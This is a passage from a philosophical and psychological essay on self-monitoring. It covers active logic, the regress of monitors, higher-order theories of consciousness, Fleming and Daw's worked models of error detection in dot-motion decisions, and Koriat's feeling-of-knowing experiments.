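When decoded, g states that the system cannot prove g. If the system proved g, it would also prove Theorem("g"), because Theorem represents provability. But it would also prove the negation of Theorem("g") from g and the line above. A consistent system therefore does not prove g, which is what g states, so g is true. Arithmetic can contain statements about itself without contradiction, but it cannot prove some of the true ones.

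This removes one possible reason for accepting Comte's first step, that self-reference is incoherent. But it gives no example of self-observation, because Gödel's arithmetic is a body of statements and contains no process that finds anything out. Perlis himself doubts that g refers to anything, since the link between g and its own unprovability depends on a code that logicians agreed on, and he holds that representation requires an agent who intends one thing to stand for another. That is a strong claim about meaning, and monitoring may not depend on it, because a signal can carry information about a process simply by being caused by it, even if no one has agreed on how to read it.

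Harmless self-reference, however, undermines the argument that a model must be separate from a process because it can misrepresent that process. "This sentence has six words" is wrong about itself. A better argument is that monitoring updates something in response to how the work is going. The false sentence does not change in response to its own length. If a writer counts the words and changes "six" to "five", she produces a later version based on the earlier one. An update has a before and an after, so self-monitoring needs at least two states, even if they are successive states of the same process.

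### A reasoner that looks back one step

Perlis has designed a reasoner that works in this way. Active logic, as he calls it, is a system of inference in which every step takes time and the reasoner keeps track of the time. Suppose it holds both P and "if P then Q" at time t. An ordinary logic would treat Q as already settled. Active logic adds Q at time t + 1. It also has a clock rule:

from Now(t), infer Now(t + 1).

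A belief about what time it is therefore leads to its own replacement.

Suppose that at time 5 a robot believes both that a door is open and that it is not open. At time 6, the robot uses another rule to check the previous step, finds the contradiction and adds the statement Contradiction(5). It can use this record of an error in its own reasoning in later steps. It might trust neither belief until it has taken another sensor reading.

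Inferring Q is ordinary reasoning and recording the contradiction is reasoning about reasoning, but the same machinery does both. Each inference uses the previous step to add something to the current one. Perlis says the two kinds of reasoning seem to belong to different levels only to people who learned the distinction in a logic class. He is right about the machinery, but the clash at time 5 and the record of it at time 6 are different states. The record contains information about the clash and can change what the robot does next. Active logic therefore meets the separate-states standard for self-monitoring without having a separate monitor.

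In this reasoning system, time partly replaces Tarski's levels, since each step draws on the one before. Unlike Tarski's hierarchy, though, the system allows a sentence to describe itself, for instance as the first sentence inferred at a certain time, or to refer to a later sentence that refers back to it. Perlis points out that none of this gives the reasoner a sense of "me".

He would like a reasoner that could go further and conclude that its present activity, including the reasoning that led to this conclusion, is taking too long and must stop. In 2008 he and his colleagues had not yet built one. A student could face the same problem if she has spent ten minutes wondering whether to keep studying and realises that the wondering is now wasting time. She can notice how the last ten minutes went and decide to stop, without her thought having to observe itself. Her decision also ends the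 thought she is having at that moment, so she can control her present thinking even though she has monitored it only up to a moment ago.

Perlis's own engineering is more conventional. His "metacognitive loop" is a meta-level module that compares a system's expectations with its observations, assesses any mismatch and recommends a response, such as repeating a sensor reading or asking for help. The system then carries out the repair. The module needs little information about the system beyond some of its expectations and observations. Perlis concedes that if one part monitors another without any self-reference, the two are in effect distinct systems passing information between them.

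### Who monitors the monitor?

Dehaene's observing processors and Perlis's module both invite a further objection. If the work needs a monitor because it can go wrong, the monitor can go wrong too. The regress argument runs as follows:

1. We can rely on a process only if something monitors it.
2. The monitor is a further process, distinct from the one it monitors.
3. So we can rely on the monitor only if yet another process monitors it, and so on without end.

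The usual reply denies the first premise by holding that a finite chain, which Nelson and Narens's framework allows, is enough. Suppose a student gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, a first check finds 8 of the mistakes, and a second check finds one of the remaining 2. The second check was worth doing even though nobody checked it, because she hands in a paper with one mistake instead of two.

The reply refutes the claim that monitoring can never get started, but it does not explain why anyone should trust the top level of the chain. Adding another level helps only to the extent that it catches errors the others miss, so one with the same blind spots adds very little. At some point, the grounds for trust have to come from outside the chain. When the student gets her paper back, she learns how good her final check was, and over several exams she learns how far to trust it. The chain can end at a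 level that nobody monitors at the time, as long as people can eventually judge from the results how well that level works.

*Metacognitive and Non-Metacognitive Processes in Arithmetic Performance* says that people usually manage only two or three levels of thoughts about thoughts. Its example is a question from James Joyce's *Ulysses* about Bloom's thoughts about Stephen's thoughts about Bloom's thoughts about Stephen, which most readers have to unpack one clause at a time. This limit on human reasoning has no bearing on whether a longer chain is possible.

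The regress is even less worrying when the checks happen one after another. The same student can solve a problem, check the solution, and later wonder whether she checked it properly. Any check can itself be checked later, but at any given moment she has made only a finite number, and the latest is unchecked. Comte's argument and the regress both assume that observer and observed must exist at the same time, so neither has much force once a later stage of a process can examine an earlier one.

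The regress is harder to stop when it concerns the self. *“I” and “Me”*, a paper on the self and consciousness, considers a person with schizophrenia who experiences her thoughts as a demon's. The thought "I experience my thoughts as a demon's" seems to leave an "I" who experiences them as alien, but in theory she could come to experience that thought as alien too. An observer who must always stand outside what she observes can never observe herself, but monitoring does not require her to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes consciousness of oneself from consciousness of a particular thought one has, and a student who notices a gap in her proof needs only information about the proof.

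### One conscious state or two?

Philosophers of consciousness also disagree about whether observer and observed are distinct. Higher-order theories, as Scholarpedia's *Higher-order theories of consciousness* defines them, explain why some mental states are conscious and others are not by appeal to further mental states that represent a person as being in the original states. In David Rosenthal's version, a person's perception of a red tomato is conscious when she also has a suitable thought that she is seeing red. The perception and the thought about it are two separate states.

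This does not start a regress, because the higher-order thought need not itself be conscious. It becomes conscious only if a third state represents it. *How to Analyze (Intentional) Consciousness in Terms of Meta-Belief and Temporal Awareness* defends a related theory, using the example of someone looking at a chestnut tree. On this theory, introspective awareness requires her to believe that she now believes that she is seeing the tree, but it requires no further belief about that belief.

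A more troublesome objection is that two distinct states can fail to match. Suppose someone thinks "I am seeing red" while her visual system registers green, or while she is in no visual state at all. The theory then has to say which state is conscious, and in the second case there is no visual state for the thought to make conscious. Rosenthal replies that consciousness is a matter of how one's mental life appears to oneself, so for this person it is just as if she were seeing red. Critics find it hard to accept that a conscious experience could consist of a thought about an experience that does not exist.

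Same-order theories avoid the gap by treating a perception and the awareness of it as one state. Uriah Kriegel holds that a conscious perception of a tomato represents both the tomato and itself. Since the awareness belongs to the perception, it cannot occur without the perception. The main difficulty is explaining how a state could represent itself. On many accounts, one thing represents another partly because of a causal link between them, and nothing causes itself. Kriegel answers that a conscious state has parts. One part represents another part directly, and so represents the whole indirectly, much as a photograph of the front of a house is a photograph of the house.

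This answer makes the theory more plausible and brings it closer to Rosenthal's. Kriegel insists that the parts form an integrated whole rather than two states side by side. This integration may matter a great deal for what it is like to see a tomato, but it makes little difference to monitoring, because in both theories one thing carries information about another and could in principle misrepresent it. Whether we call them two states or two parts of one state is then largely a matter of terminology.

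The mismatch that creates a problem for Rosenthal's theory is also common in monitoring. If a student feels that she knows a name that isn't in her memory, we can call the feeling a false alarm without deciding whether a conscious state of knowing the name existed.

Perlis's boldest claims are also about consciousness. In *Consciousness as Self-Function* (1997), he asks what would remain of an experience if one removed the colours, the shapes and finally every thought. He conjectures that a bare awareness would remain, a process that takes note of itself, and that this may be computational. He also describes a more practical use for a self-model. To correct "this is a dog" to "this is a wolf", an agent has to treat the first belief as something inside the agent that can differ from the animal in front of it. This point is relevant to error correction whether or not the bare awareness exists.

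Csíkos argues that metacognition and consciousness are independent concepts. John Flavell, who introduced the term "metamemory", made awareness part of his account, whereas Nelson's two levels require only flows of information. Csíkos cites Diana and Reder, who define metacognition as information about a cognitive state and accept that it can be unconscious. Comstock (2019), in *What do we need to know to know that animals are conscious*, regards the idea that metacognition and consciousness can occur separately as a problem and proposes to define a conscious kind of metacognition. Even this proposal adds consciousness to the definition of metacognition, so we cannot tell from a theory of consciousness alone whether a system monitors itself.

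### Monitoring as part of control

Higher-order theories and Nelson's use of Tarski share the assumption that monitoring a thought involves a second representation that is about the first. The philosopher Joëlle Proust rejects this as a general requirement. She argues that we cannot infer from the word "metacognition" alone that what it names is second-order (Proust, 2019). She adds in a footnote that "meta" in ancient Greek meant "after", "over" and "between", among other things, but not "about". She prefers to define metacognition by its function, as a set of abilities that allow an individual to monitor and control their own cognitive activity.

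According to Proust, representing one's own thought as a thought requires concepts, such as a concept of oneself, and reference to what that thought is about. A student who thinks "I believe that Canberra is the capital, but my memory for capitals is poor" meets these requirements, and Proust calls her metacognition conceptual. In procedural metacognition, monitoring is part of carrying out the task, as when a feeling of knowing keeps a student searching for a name. The feeling grows or fades depending on how quickly parts of the name come to mind, and she doesn't need to think about her memory.

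Procedural metacognition may not count as introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, an introspective process must at least aim at knowledge, judgments or beliefs about mental events. The feeling of being about to remember a name, for example, may only keep the search going.

One might object that this counts too much as monitoring. A student who skips every question longer than three lines is using a cue to control her work, but the cue is a property of the question rather than of her own thinking. Proust's definition can exclude her because it requires monitoring of the individual's own cognitive activity. The definition is harder to apply to a real case, since her thinking also tends to go badly on long questions. We would have to find questions of the same length, some easy for her and some hard, and see whether she is more likely to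 skip the hard ones.

If they do, she monitors herself without any theory of her own mind. The progress of her search and the feeling that depends on it are still two states, and the feeling can mislead her about whether the name will come. Proust drops a layer of concepts and self-description but keeps the distinction between the two states.

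## Can a system catch its own errors with the evidence it decided on?

Two successive states of one process can be enough for monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense, but such a monitor may be of little use. When Ben checks Ann's total by adding up the prices she miscopied, he approves it even though it is wrong. The errors a monitor can catch depend on what information it has that the original process lacked. Psychologists have quantified this for simple decisions about faint sights and sounds.

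Fleming (2016), in *Changing our minds about changes of mind*, describes recognising an earlier mistake without feedback as a simple form of self-knowledge. *Post choice information integration* (2015) describes a debate between two families of theories about what this requires. Single-stage theories hold that confidence uses the same information as the choice. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compared three models that cover both the possibility that it does and the possibility that it doesn't.

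All three start from the same task. A person watches a cloud of dots and says whether it is drifting right or left. Call the truth d, which is +1 for right and −1 for left, each equally likely. Her visual system gives her a noisy reading x, drawn from a normal curve with mean d and standard deviation σ. Her choice a follows the sign of the reading: +1 if x is above zero, and −1 otherwise. Her confidence is the probability that a = d, given whatever information she uses to judge it. The models differ in that information:

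- In the first-order model, she uses x, the reading that settled the choice.
- In the post-decisional model, she takes a further reading y after choosing and uses the sum x + y.
- In the second-order model, she uses a separate reading y and the choice a, but has no direct access to x.

### Why one reading never opposes its own choice

Bayes' rule gives the first-order confidence. Because the two directions are equally likely beforehand, only the heights of the two normal curves at x matter. The ratio of the "left" curve to the "right" curve is

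exp(−[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2σ²) = exp(−2x/σ²),

and therefore

P(d = +1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x/σ²)).

If σ is 1 and the reading is 0.2, then exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, and the person's confidence in "right" is 1/(1 + 0.67), or about 0.60.

If x is positive, the exponential is smaller than 1, so the probability of "right" is above one half and she chooses "right". If x is negative, the probability of "right" is below one half, so she chooses "left", and her confidence in "left" is above one half. At x = 0, her confidence is exactly one half. She can never conclude that her choice was probably wrong, because a reading that favoured the other direction would have made her choose that direction.

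The bound doesn't depend on the normal curve. An ideal chooser with two options picks the more probable one, and since the two probabilities add up to 1, the chosen option has a probability of at least one half.

When the dots drift left, noise still puts the reading above zero on about 16% of trials, so she wrongly chooses "right" and is more confident in it than in "left". But she tends to be less confident when she is wrong, because readings average about 0.53 when she chooses "right" incorrectly and 1.29 when she chooses it correctly. She could ask for another look whenever her confidence is below 0.7, much as the student in the exam leaves an answer blank when her confidence is too low. First-order confidence can therefore guide control, although it can never favour the rejected option.

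As the dots' drift gets stronger, people's confidence typically rises on correct trials and falls on errors. Fleming and Daw found that all three models reproduce this pattern, so we can't use it to tell which one is correct. Confidence could fall on errors even if people didn't notice their mistakes. When the dots drift strongly to the left, a reading that ends up on the right is usually only just past zero, so even the first-order model gives low confidence.

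### Letting the evidence run on

In the post-decisional model, y has the same mean and noise as x. Their sum s = x + y has mean 2d and variance 2σ², and the same steps as before give

P(d = +1 | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2s/σ²)).

The formula is the same as for a single reading, with s in place of x. But x alone determined the choice, so s can now have the opposite sign. Suppose x is 0.2, so the person chooses "right", and then y is −1. The sum is −0.8, exp(1.6) is about 4.95, and her confidence in "right" drops to 1/5.95, or about 0.17, so she now thinks she was probably wrong.

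A single mechanism can catch its own errors if it keeps running after it makes a choice. Pleskac and Busemeyer (2007) built such a model from the diffusion model of decisions in *A Dynamic and Stochastic Theory of Choice, Response Time, and Confidence*. In their example, a listener hears white noise and has to say whether it contains a faint tone. Her evidence starts at zero if she has no bias. It drifts upward at an average rate δ if there is a tone and downward at the same rate if there is none, with random fluctuations of variance σ² per second. She says "yes" when the evidence reaches an upper threshold θ, and "no" when it reaches −θ.

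The standard version doesn't explain why people are more confident in some "yes" responses than in others. If accumulation stops at the threshold, every "yes" ends with the same amount of evidence, so the listener should be equally confident in all of them. Pleskac and Busemeyer therefore let the evidence accumulate for a further time τ, which they set at 0.7 seconds based on how long people take to rate their confidence. At the end of this time, the evidence after a "yes" is normally distributed with variance σ²τ. Its mean is θ + δτ if there was a tone and θ − δτ if there was not.

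Evidence that arrives after a decision can expose an error. If θ, δ and σ are all 1, the listener is right about 88% of the time. When she wrongly says "yes", her evidence is at 1. After another 0.7 seconds (τ = 0.7), it averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.84, and it is below zero in about 36% of these cases. After a correct "yes", it averages 1.7 and is below zero only 2% of the time. If τ were zero, her evidence would still be at 1 after every "yes", so it would never be below zero.

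Zero total evidence is a natural threshold for a change of mind. *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* notes that optimal confidence is one half at that point and lower when the evidence opposes the choice. Pleskac and Busemeyer's listener only uses her evidence to rate her confidence, from "doubtful" to "perfectly confident", but she could also use it to take back her answer.

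The same source of evidence can correct an error it helped to cause. Wrong choices tend to come from an unlucky run of samples, and later samples are unlikely to repeat the bad luck. *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring* notes that, on average, further samples support correct choices and conflict with wrong ones.

People can change their minds after a choice by using information that reached their senses before they chose but that they processed only afterwards. In *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) discuss work by Resulaj and colleagues that found this, and they conclude that confidence and error monitoring both rely on processing after the decision, within the systems that made it.

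*Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations* points out that continuing to accumulate evidence after a decision improves confidence only if it adds more signal than noise. *Evidence or Confidence* objects that most attempts to get confidence out of the diffusion model make it less elegant by adding assumptions and components that the original did not need. Pleskac and Busemeyer's addition is modest, but it requires a record of the choice, which the plain decision process does not need. Evidence below zero indicates an error only if the system remembers that it said "yes". The running total and the record of the choice are two states, even though one mechanism produced both.

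### Judging one's own choice as if it were someone else's

Fleming and Daw introduce the second-order model with an example of two people. One watches the dots and presses a button. The other watches the same dots, sees which button the first person pressed, and judges whether it was correct. She doesn't know how the dots looked to the first person, so she has to infer it from how they looked to her and from the button press. Fleming and Daw propose that people can apply the same calculation to their own choices.

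Both readings are likely to be positive when the dots drift right, because both depend on the true direction. The model therefore uses ρ, the correlation between the noise in x and the noise in y. If ρ = 0, a misleading x doesn't make y any more or less likely to be misleading. If ρ = 1 and the noise levels are equal, the readings are identical and the second-order model reduces to the first-order one.

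Suppose both readings have a standard deviation of 1 and the choice was "right". The odds that the choice is correct are

exp(2y) × P(a = +1 | y, d = +1) / P(a = +1 | y, d = −1).

The exponential is what y indicates about the dots. The fraction is what the choice itself indicates, namely how much more likely it would be if the dots really were drifting right. To calculate it, the monitor has to estimate x. In an appendix, Fleming and Daw show that, given y and d, x follows a normal curve with mean d + ρ(y − d) and variance 1 − ρ² when the noise is equal. The probability of choosing "right" is therefore

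P(a = +1 | y, d) = Φ([d + ρ(y − d)] / √(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ(u) is the share of the standard normal curve that lies below u.

With the same numbers as before, x is 0.2, the choice is "right", and an independent y is −1. The exponential is exp(−2), about 0.135. With ρ = 0, the chance of choosing "right" is Φ(1) = 0.841 if the dots drift right and Φ(−1) = 0.159 if they drift left, a ratio of 5.30. The odds are 0.135 × 5.30, or 0.72, so confidence is 0.72/1.72, about 0.42.

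The post-decisional model gave 0.17 for the same two readings. It had access to x, so its estimate reflected how weak the evidence for "right" had been. The second-order monitor uses only the fact that x was positive, and a positive reading is correct 84% of the time. This is a drawback of separation, because a monitor without access to the original evidence can't distinguish a narrow decision from an easy one.

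Its past choice partly makes up for this. When y is 0, it gives no information about the dots, but the monitor's confidence in the choice is still 0.84 because the choices are usually right. A person who has forgotten why she chose a route may trust it for a similar reason.

### How many errors the monitor catches

We can count an error as caught when confidence in the choice drops below one half. With independent readings, confidence in a "right" choice drops below one half when 5.30 × exp(2y) < 1, which means y < −½ ln 5.30 ≈ −0.83.

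Suppose the dots are drifting left and she has wrongly chosen "right". Since the readings are independent, y still follows a normal curve around −1. The cut-off lies 0.17 standard deviations above that mean, and Φ(0.17) is about 0.57, so the monitor catches about 57% of these errors. If they are drifting right, y centres on +1, and the cut-off is 1.83 standard deviations below the mean. Φ(−1.83) is about 0.03, so the monitor wrongly flags about 3% of correct choices. The figures for "left" choices are the same by symmetry.

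At ρ = 0.6, √(1 − ρ²) is 0.8, and confidence drops below one half when

exp(2y) × Φ(0.5 + 0.75y) / Φ(−0.5 + 0.75y) < 1.

This has no neat solution, but trying values shows that the two sides are equal at about y = −0.54, where 0.340 × 0.538/0.183 = 1.00. The cut-off is closer to zero than before, so weaker contrary evidence can raise an alarm. But contrary evidence is now rarer. For x to be positive when the truth is −1, its noise must exceed 1, and when it does, it averages 1.53. On average, 60% of that noise also appears in y, which moves the mean of y on error trials from −1 to about −0.08.

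To find the share of errors caught, let u be the noise in x and φ(u) the height of the normal curve at u. The cut-off corresponds to noise in y of −0.54 + 1 = 0.46. Adding up over all the values of u that produce an error gives

∫₁^∞ φ(u) Φ((0.46 − 0.6u)/0.8) du ≈ 0.047.

Errors of this kind have a total probability of 0.159, so the monitor catches 0.047/0.159, or about 30%, of them. It again flags about 3% of correct choices. At ρ = 1, y equals x, so y is positive whenever the choice is "right", and the monitor catches no errors.

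The same calculation at two further correlations shows how steadily the monitor's usefulness declines:

| Correlation between the errors | Cut-off for y after "right" | Errors caught | Correct choices flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.83 | 57% | 3% |
| 0.3 | −0.71 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.6 | −0.54 | 30% | 3% |
| 0.9 | −0.27 | 13% | 2% |
| 1 | none | 0% | 0% |

Fleming and Daw found the same trend in simulations with 10,000 trials at each setting. Even an independent monitor misses 43% of errors, because its reading is as noisy as the one it checks. Reversing every choice it flags would raise the person's accuracy from 84% to 90%. The post-decisional model, which keeps x and adds an independent y, misses 33% of errors, with about 3% false alarms. Reversing the choices it flags would raise accuracy to 92%.

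### When correlation is a poor guide

When the two readings are equally noisy, correlation measures how separate the monitor is, as the table suggests, but it can be very misleading when one reading is noisier than the other.

A monitor that receives a blurred copy of x, with fresh noise as large as the original, catches no mistakes. The table suggests that it should catch some, since the correlation between the errors is about 0.71. But everything the monitor knows about the dots comes through x, so its confidence is an average of the first-order confidences for every x that fits the copy and the choice. Each of those is at least one half, so the average is too. Ben would be in this position if he had only a smudged photocopy of Ann's column. He might read some figures differently from her, but he would have no reason to trust his reading over hers.

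Perfect correlation can also be harmless. Suppose the noise in y is always half the noise in x, with the same sign. The dots drift left, the noise in x is 1.5, and x comes out at 0.5, so the person chooses "right". The noise in y is 0.75, so y comes out at −0.25. If the dots had been drifting right, the noise in y would have had to be −1.25 to give the same y. The noise in x would then have been −2.5, putting x at −1.5, and she would have chosen "left". She chose "right", so the dots must be drifting left. A monitor that uses the exact relation between the two readings would catch about 99% of errors this way.

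The more accurate question is therefore whether the monitor has information about the truth that the choice did not use. If the monitor's reading and the reading behind the choice are equally noisy, a lower correlation between them means the monitor has more of this information. A copy of the choice's reading with noise added provides none, however different it looks from the original.

### Looking for a second reading in behaviour

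Researchers can't observe x or y directly in a person, so they look for effects that only some of the models predict, such as a difference in confidence between ratings made before and after a choice. The first-order model predicts no difference, because the choice adds no information to the reading. In the second-order model, the choice is extra information, and Fleming and Daw predicted that rating afterwards would make people less confident overall but better at telling their correct answers from their errors.

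Fleming and Daw came across a suitable experiment by Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń after finishing their simulations. Participants studied an anagram, saw a word and decided whether it was the solution. One group rated their confidence after deciding, and another after seeing the word but before deciding. Those who decided first were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They were also somewhat less confident, but that difference was not statistically significant.

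Kvam and colleagues compared people who made a choice about moving dots with people who only made an arbitrary mouse click. Confidence was less extreme and more accurate after a real choice. This supports Fleming and Daw's second-order model, which would predict the effect, but it does not rule out other explanations. The dots stayed on the screen after the choice, and Kvam and colleagues suggested that choosing interferes with the evidence people gather afterwards.

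Another approach compares the quality of the choices with that of the confidence ratings. The signal-detection measure d′ can describe how well a person tells left from right. Maniscalco and Lau devised meta-d′, which uses the same units to describe how well her confidence separates her correct answers from her incorrect ones. The two scores are equal in an ideal first-order system. A meta-d′ higher than d′ suggests that the monitor used information that was unavailable for the choice. Fleming and Daw report routinely finding such values in their data, although Maniscalco and Lau had suggested that estimation errors or a shifting standard for choosing could produce them. Researchers can look for a similar excess of meta-d′ over d′ in language models.

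In Jang, Wallsten and Huber's model of confidence in memory, greater separation makes confidence ratings less accurate. This model also has two samples of evidence, one for recalling an item and one for rating confidence, but confidence follows performance more closely when the two samples are more correlated. Fleming and Daw trace the difference to how each model forms confidence. Jang and colleagues compare the rating sample with fixed cut-offs, whereas the second-order model infers from the choice what probably caused it. Fleming and Daw suggest experiments to test which prediction holds.

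### What the bound assumes

The bound of one half applies to an ideal chooser, but a real system's confidence in its choice can fall below one half if it chooses badly. Suppose the dots drift left on nine trials out of ten, and the person ignores this when she chooses but remembers it when she rates her confidence. A reading of 0.2 leads her to say "right". The reading favours "right" by about 1.5 to 1, but the usual drift favours "left" by 9 to 1, so her confidence in "right" should be only about 0.14. She has caught her error with the same reading, by taking the usual drift into account the second time.

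Ann's second pass through her copied column can expose a slip in the carrying for the same reason. A system's confidence in its choice can also fall below one half if it chooses at random. For example, the program that picks a language model's tokens sometimes picks one that the network gave a low probability, so first-order information would be enough to cast doubt on that choice.

With more than two options, a system can rate its choice as more likely wrong than right and still have no better answer. If it gives three answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it chooses the first, even though it puts the probability of error at 0.60. For Fleming and Daw, detecting an error means rating an alternative above the option already chosen. An ideal first-order system can't do that, however many options it has.

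These calculations also assume that the monitor has exact values for the noise in each reading and the correlation between the errors. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 but the monitor treats the readings as independent. It then flags an error only when y falls below −0.83 instead of −0.54, and catches about 19% of errors instead of 30%. Such mistakes can make a person systematically overconfident or underconfident. Fleming and Daw leave open how people learn the noise and correlation in their own readings, and in a later review Fleming argues that confidence in one's own decisions depends on a model of one's own cognitive system, which may be inaccurate. The one-half threshold is also a simplification, because a person for whom missed errors have serious consequences might reasonably raise the alarm at 0.7.

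### Where the second signal could be

To catch its own errors, an ideal system needs information beyond the evidence it used to choose, either new evidence or a reading whose errors are at least partly independent. A less than ideal system can also catch some errors by reworking the old evidence more carefully. Nelson and Narens don't require a signal separate from the one used to choose, so a first-order system can monitor itself, for instance by asking for help when in doubt, even if it can never tell that the other option was better.

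Fleming and Daw's model is deliberately neutral about where the extra information comes from. The two readings might travel along parallel pathways in the brain, or y might come from the same neural activity as x at a later moment. It might also be a noisy read-out of x, though a read-out that only adds noise would not expose any errors. An ideal monitor with two equally noisy readings and a correlation of 0.6 between them catches 30% of errors, whether the readings come from two people, two regions of one brain, or one region at two different times.

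## Do people and animals have a separate monitor?

The calculations for the moving dots give the same results wherever the second reading originates, so we need experiments to find where it originates in a real brain. The oldest experiments concern memory, which Nelson and Narens built their framework to describe. For example, a student can't recall a composer's name but feels sure that she knows it and would recognise it in a list. Either something in her has checked that the name is in her memory, or she is guessing from other evidence.

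Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. When participants could not recall an item, their feeling of knowing it predicted fairly well whether they would later recognise it. Hart suggested that people have a memory-monitoring process that detects whether an item is in storage. This would be useful to anyone whose retrieval often fails, because they could look up a missing item instead of continuing to search for it, and avoid relearning one that is already stored.

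Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares such a monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which lists the names of files. A user can check whether a file exists without opening it, and the explanation doesn't require a small person inside the computer who reads the files. A memory with a directory would have both a separate monitoring part and a separate signal, because the listing doesn't depend on whether the file opens. On this view, when a name is on the tip of the tongue, retrieval is stuck but the directory still works. Taken to its limit, the idea implies that the monitor still detects the right answer even when the search has turned up a wrong one.

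Koriat rejects the idea of a directory. In his accessibility model, the student can only search her memory, and a failed search still brings up fragments, such as a first letter or the titles of a few pieces. The more fragments come to mind, and the more easily they come, the stronger her feeling of knowing. She can't check directly whether the fragments are correct, so when the search brings up wrong ones, her feeling of knowing is misleading too.

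Both accounts explain why feelings of knowing are usually right. In Hart's account, the monitor reads the memory store. In Koriat's account, most of what comes to mind about a stored item is correct, so the amount that comes to mind is a good guide to whether the person knows the item. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter needs cases in which wrong information comes to mind.

### Counting the wrong letters

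An earlier experiment by Blake had come close. People memorised strings of three letters, and those who failed to recall a whole string said whether they would recognise it. They said yes in 32% of cases when they had recalled no letters and in 73% when they had recalled two. But Blake made everyone write down three letters, guessing if necessary, and counted only the correct ones. The result therefore shows that people who know more feel that they know more, but doesn't explain why.

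Koriat let people leave out letters when recalling a string, and counted the wrong letters they reported as well as the correct ones. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, each for one second. After each string, they named the ink colours of words for 18 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing. They then reported as many letters as they could, rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it out from eight options.

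| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

The critical comparison holds the number of correct letters constant and varies the number of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 such comparisons, people who reported more wrong letters felt more sure that they would recognise the string. In 15 of 19, they actually recognised it less often. On two trials, a participant reported four wrong letters, and the average rating was 90. Both times, the letters were the string from the previous trial.

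The ratings were still useful overall, because 88.8% of the reported letters were correct. The total number of letters a person reported correlated with the number of correct letters (0.83) but not with the number of wrong ones. So a monitor that only counted letters would do well in this task without any access to the stored string.

The scoring rule slightly complicates the result. Participants earned a point for each correct letter but lost all their points for a trial if any letter they reported was wrong, so they had reason to report only letters they were confident about. The number of letters they reported therefore depended partly on monitoring, which may explain some of the relation between that number and the feeling of knowing. Koriat also warns that the evidence is correlational and the task rather artificial.

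One of Koriat's findings even seems to favour Hart. When people reported four letters, they gave higher ratings if all four were right (88.6) than if some were wrong (82.0), so their ratings reflected accuracy as well as the number of letters reported. Koriat suspected that this was because correct letters were easier to retrieve. In a second experiment, with 24 students and five-letter strings, he timed how long people took to start answering. They took 1.8 seconds on average when they reported five letters and 5.6 seconds when they reported one. Among reports of the same length, the more accurate ones generally began sooner. People also gave higher ratings after quick reports than after slow ones of the same length, though the difference was small (43.1 against 38.8).

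How quickly a letter comes to mind gives some indication of whether it is correct, which a list of the letters alone does not. But the same retrieval attempt produces both the letters and their speed, so a fault in retrieval can distort both. For example, a letter that comes quickly because it was in the last string will feel right even if it isn't in the current one.

### Questions that mislead

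Nonsense strings are useful because nobody knows anything about them beforehand, but people seldom need to remember one. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) tested general knowledge instead. He classified questions by how often they brought any answer to mind and by how many of those answers were correct. People had stronger feelings of knowing for questions that more often brought an answer to mind, whether or not they later recognised the right one.

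A few questions mostly bring wrong answers to mind. For example, many people think of Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia. Koriat and Helstrup report that for such questions the relation reversed, and stronger feelings of knowing after a failed recall went with worse recognition. This is hard to explain with a directory. A damaged directory would give unreliable answers, but it has no obvious reason to give the opposite of the right answer on just those questions where the search goes wrong. Koriat (2002), in *Metacognition research*, describes a general shift away from direct access, although some researchers still held to it.

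Hart may still have been right about the timing. Koriat and Helstrup describe work by Reder and Ritter, who asked people to decide quickly whether they could retrieve the answer to an arithmetic problem or would have to calculate it. People were more likely to say they knew the answer if they had seen the parts of the problem many times, but the availability of the answer had no such effect. Someone who has often seen 23 and 17 might feel that she knows 23 × 17 even if she never learned the answer.

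A first feeling of knowing can arise before retrieval, from the familiarity of the question. Koriat and Helstrup favour a two-stage account in which familiarity influences whether people search their memory at all, and the fragments they retrieve then become the basis for the feeling. The early signal is partly independent of the answer, but it is information about the question. It can therefore help a student decide where to start in an exam, but it is much less useful for finding out whether the answer she then writes down is wrong.

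### Testing a memory in order to judge it

Nelson and Dunlosky found in 1991 that people's judgments of learning are far more accurate after a short delay. *Does the Sensitivity of Judgments of Learning...* (Dunlosky and Nelson, 1994) repeated the comparison with two methods of study.

Thirty-six students studied pairs of unrelated nouns, such as "ocean" and "tree", for ten seconds each. For half the pairs they formed a mental image that joined the two words, and for the other half they repeated the words aloud. Either immediately after the students studied a pair or at least 30 seconds later, the experimenters showed them the first word alone and asked how confident they were that they would recall the second in about ten minutes.

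Dunlosky and Nelson measured accuracy with a statistic called gamma. Take every pair of items of which a student later recalled one and forgot the other. Let C be the number of times she had given the recalled item the higher rating, and D the number of times she had given it the lower one, leaving out ties. Then

γ = (C − D) / (C + D).

A gamma of 1 means she rated every recalled item above every forgotten one, and 0 means her ratings were no better than chance. The share of untied comparisons she got right is (1 + γ)/2.

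| Method of study | Gamma, immediate | Gamma, delayed | Comparisons right, immediate | Comparisons right, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental image | 0.10 | 0.72 | 55% | 86% |
| Repetition aloud | 0.29 | 0.93 | 65% | 97% |

The students who judged immediately were little better than chance with the images. With repetition, they later recalled only 38% of the items they had rated 80 immediately, compared with 67% of the items rated 80 after a delay. Other experimenters have found the effect many times. Rhodes and Tauber's 2011 meta-analysis found an average gamma of 0.42 for immediate judgments and 0.77 for delayed ones.

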